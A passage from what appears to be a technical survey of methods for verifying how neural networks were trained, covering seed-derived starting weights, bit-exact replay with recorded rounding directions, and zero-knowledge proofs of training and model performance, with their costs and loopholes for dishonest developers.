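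Older models trained without a recorded seed cannot meet the requirement. If the developer still has the starting weights, statistical tests can expose a careless substitution but not a deliberate one. Retraining from a certified seed would cost about as much as the original run and produce a different model. A public list of older models that the verifier accepts without proof might be more practical. The list could include only files shown to have existed before the verifier announced it, so that developers could not prepare new ones for it. The verifier would still have no proof of how the listed models were trained.

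### Data that do not exist yet

Choi and colleagues say that their uniqueness defence does not apply to reinforcement learning, online training (where data arrive during the run), or methods that train several models together. Their seed depends on the complete dataset. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions or answers and learns from the scores they receive, and therefore produces much of its own training data. The dataset then depends on the model's weights, which depend on the seed, so the developer can never compute the seed.

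If the data arrive in known batches, Choi and colleagues derive a new seed from each batch and use it to shuffle that batch. Only the first seed determines the starting weights, since training on each later batch continues from the previous batch's weights. The batches have to be large enough that a developer cannot search for a convenient order. Twelve examples have about 479 million possible orders, fewer than the 4.3 billion values of the 32-bit number, so a developer could obtain almost any order. Fifty examples have about 3 × 10^64 possible orders, so a developer could obtain only a tiny fraction of them.

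Choi and colleagues leave a defence for the online setting to future work. The starting weights are probably the easier part, because a public beacon can supply random ones, and a model that has already been trained can use the chain of trust. Showing that the model produced the recorded data is harder. A developer could generate many answers and keep only those that push the weights in a direction it likes. The verifier could prevent this by issuing a seed for the model's random choices after the developer has committed to the current weights, then regenerating some of the answers. But a single rounding difference can change one word of an answer, and every later word depends on it, so this check works best if both parties' computers produce exactly the same numbers.

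### Repeating the whole run exactly

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a method that gives identical training results on different types of graphics processor. In the paper's setting, a client pays a company to train a model. The method is "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless it suspects something is wrong, in which case it can ask an auditor to repeat the entire run.

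The trainer and the auditor each hash their weights at regular checkpoints and combine the hashes in a tree. If the top hashes of the two trees match, all the checkpoints match. If not, they work down the tree, halving the range of checkpoints at each step, until they find the first one that differs. With 2,048 checkpoints, this takes 11 steps. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one.

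This requires the two runs to agree in every bit. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compute each layer with 64-bit numbers and round the results to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between processors. Some differences remain because two nearly equal results can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if the computers round to three decimal places, the trainer's 0.1234999 becomes 0.123, while the auditor's 0.1235001 becomes 0.124. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

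Always copying the trainer's rounding direction would create new errors. Suppose the trainer gets 0.1230001 and the auditor gets 0.1229999. Both round to 0.123, but the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. If the auditor rounded down too, it would get 0.122. So the trainer records a direction only for results close enough to a boundary, and marks the others to ignore.

The method worked for every pairing of three NVIDIA processors. Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) from random weights and fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million) on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. Training took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor does more work than the original training required, while checking a few segments would take only a fraction of that work.

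The rounding records also take up a lot of space, even after compression. They come to about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 for ResNet-50, which adds up to roughly 43 gigabytes for the short GPT-2 run and 7.5 terabytes for 100 epochs of ResNet-50. The auditor needs only about 20 to 25 of the recorded decisions in each step, but the trainer does not know in advance which ones. Srivastava and colleagues have not yet adapted the method to training distributed across many machines, which the largest models require.

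Exact repetition removes the tolerance that let a developer hide small movements towards a target, but it does not determine where the run should begin. The auditor uses the randomness that the trainer shares or, for fine-tuning, the same pretrained model, so the client should specify the seed or base model along with the data.

The rounding records also leave the trainer some choice. A trainer that knew the auditor's processor could change the recorded direction wherever its result and the auditor's fell on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Such cases are rare, so Srivastava and colleagues consider the range of possible models limited, but the GPT-2 run averaged about 21 per step, or some 45,000 in total, which allows an enormous number of combinations. The better protection is that the trainer would have to do more training to find out which model each combination produces, as when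 searching through seeds. All of these models would also be trained with the agreed data and settings.

The method needs at least one honest auditor with access to the data and weights. Some developers will not want to share them with anyone.

### Proving the run without revealing it

To prove a training run in zero knowledge, the prover first publishes commitments, short codes that fix the hidden numbers without revealing them. It then writes the computation as equations between whole numbers, with arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime p, and proves that the committed numbers satisfy the equations.

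Random checks are much faster than repeating every multiplication. Suppose a prover claims that C is the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B. Multiplying A and B the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random vector v and compare Cv with A(Bv), which takes three million. If C is wrong, the two results agree with probability at most 1/p. Zero-knowledge proofs apply similar checks to committed numbers that the verifier never sees. Liang and colleagues use such a check for the matrix products in a language model, and handle functions such as exponentials by combining equations with public tables of values.

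A proof of training has to cover the model's outputs, the gradients and the weight update at every step. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this as substantially harder than proving a single use of a finished model. Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, combines the proofs of successive steps so that the final proof stays small. For a simplified VGG-11 network with 10 million parameters, Srivastava and colleagues report a 1.36-megabyte proof that takes 22 minutes per step with batches of 16 examples. Liang and colleagues give about 15 minutes per step.

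At those speeds, proving a single epoch of CIFAR-10 (3,125 such batches) would take 33 to 48 days. Srivastava and colleagues' own method took about 6 seconds per step on the same task, or a little over 5 hours per epoch. The newer system that Liu and Sharma cite is much faster, but current language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving only how well the finished model performs. Their prototype took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though these times cover only the model's main operations, not a complete proof. Verification took less than half a second. The computation required does not depend on the length of training, because the proof does not cover training. A developer could therefore start from any weights, train on any data and still prove the same score.

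| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million parameters, fine-tuning only | 1.3–1.7 times normal training time for the auditor | From a shared seed or pretrained model |
| Proof of every step (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 10 million parameters | 15–22 minutes per step | The proof does not show that the choice was fair |
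| Proof of the result (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations | Not part of the proof |

Even a complete proof of every training step shows only that the final weights follow from the starting weights, and the prover can still choose the seed, as Tan and colleagues noted. The problem is worse when the starting weights are secret, because the verifier cannot run the KS test on them or measure their distance from the finished model.

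The prover could close this gap by also proving that the starting weights come from the required seed. For a warm start, it could prove that they match the committed final weights of an earlier proof. Either proof is needed only once per run, so it should add little computation to that of proving thousands of training steps. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, already has developers commit to their data and weights and prove that training produced those weights. Auditors can then request proofs of further properties. If the commitment included the starting weights, auditors could also request proof that they came from the required seed.

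*VRMaaS* (2026) cites VeriLoRA, a system from the same year that uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify the fine-tuning of large language models. Proving the fine-tuning alone would not show how the base model was trained.

It is unclear whether any scheme in actual use fixes the starting weights of large training runs.
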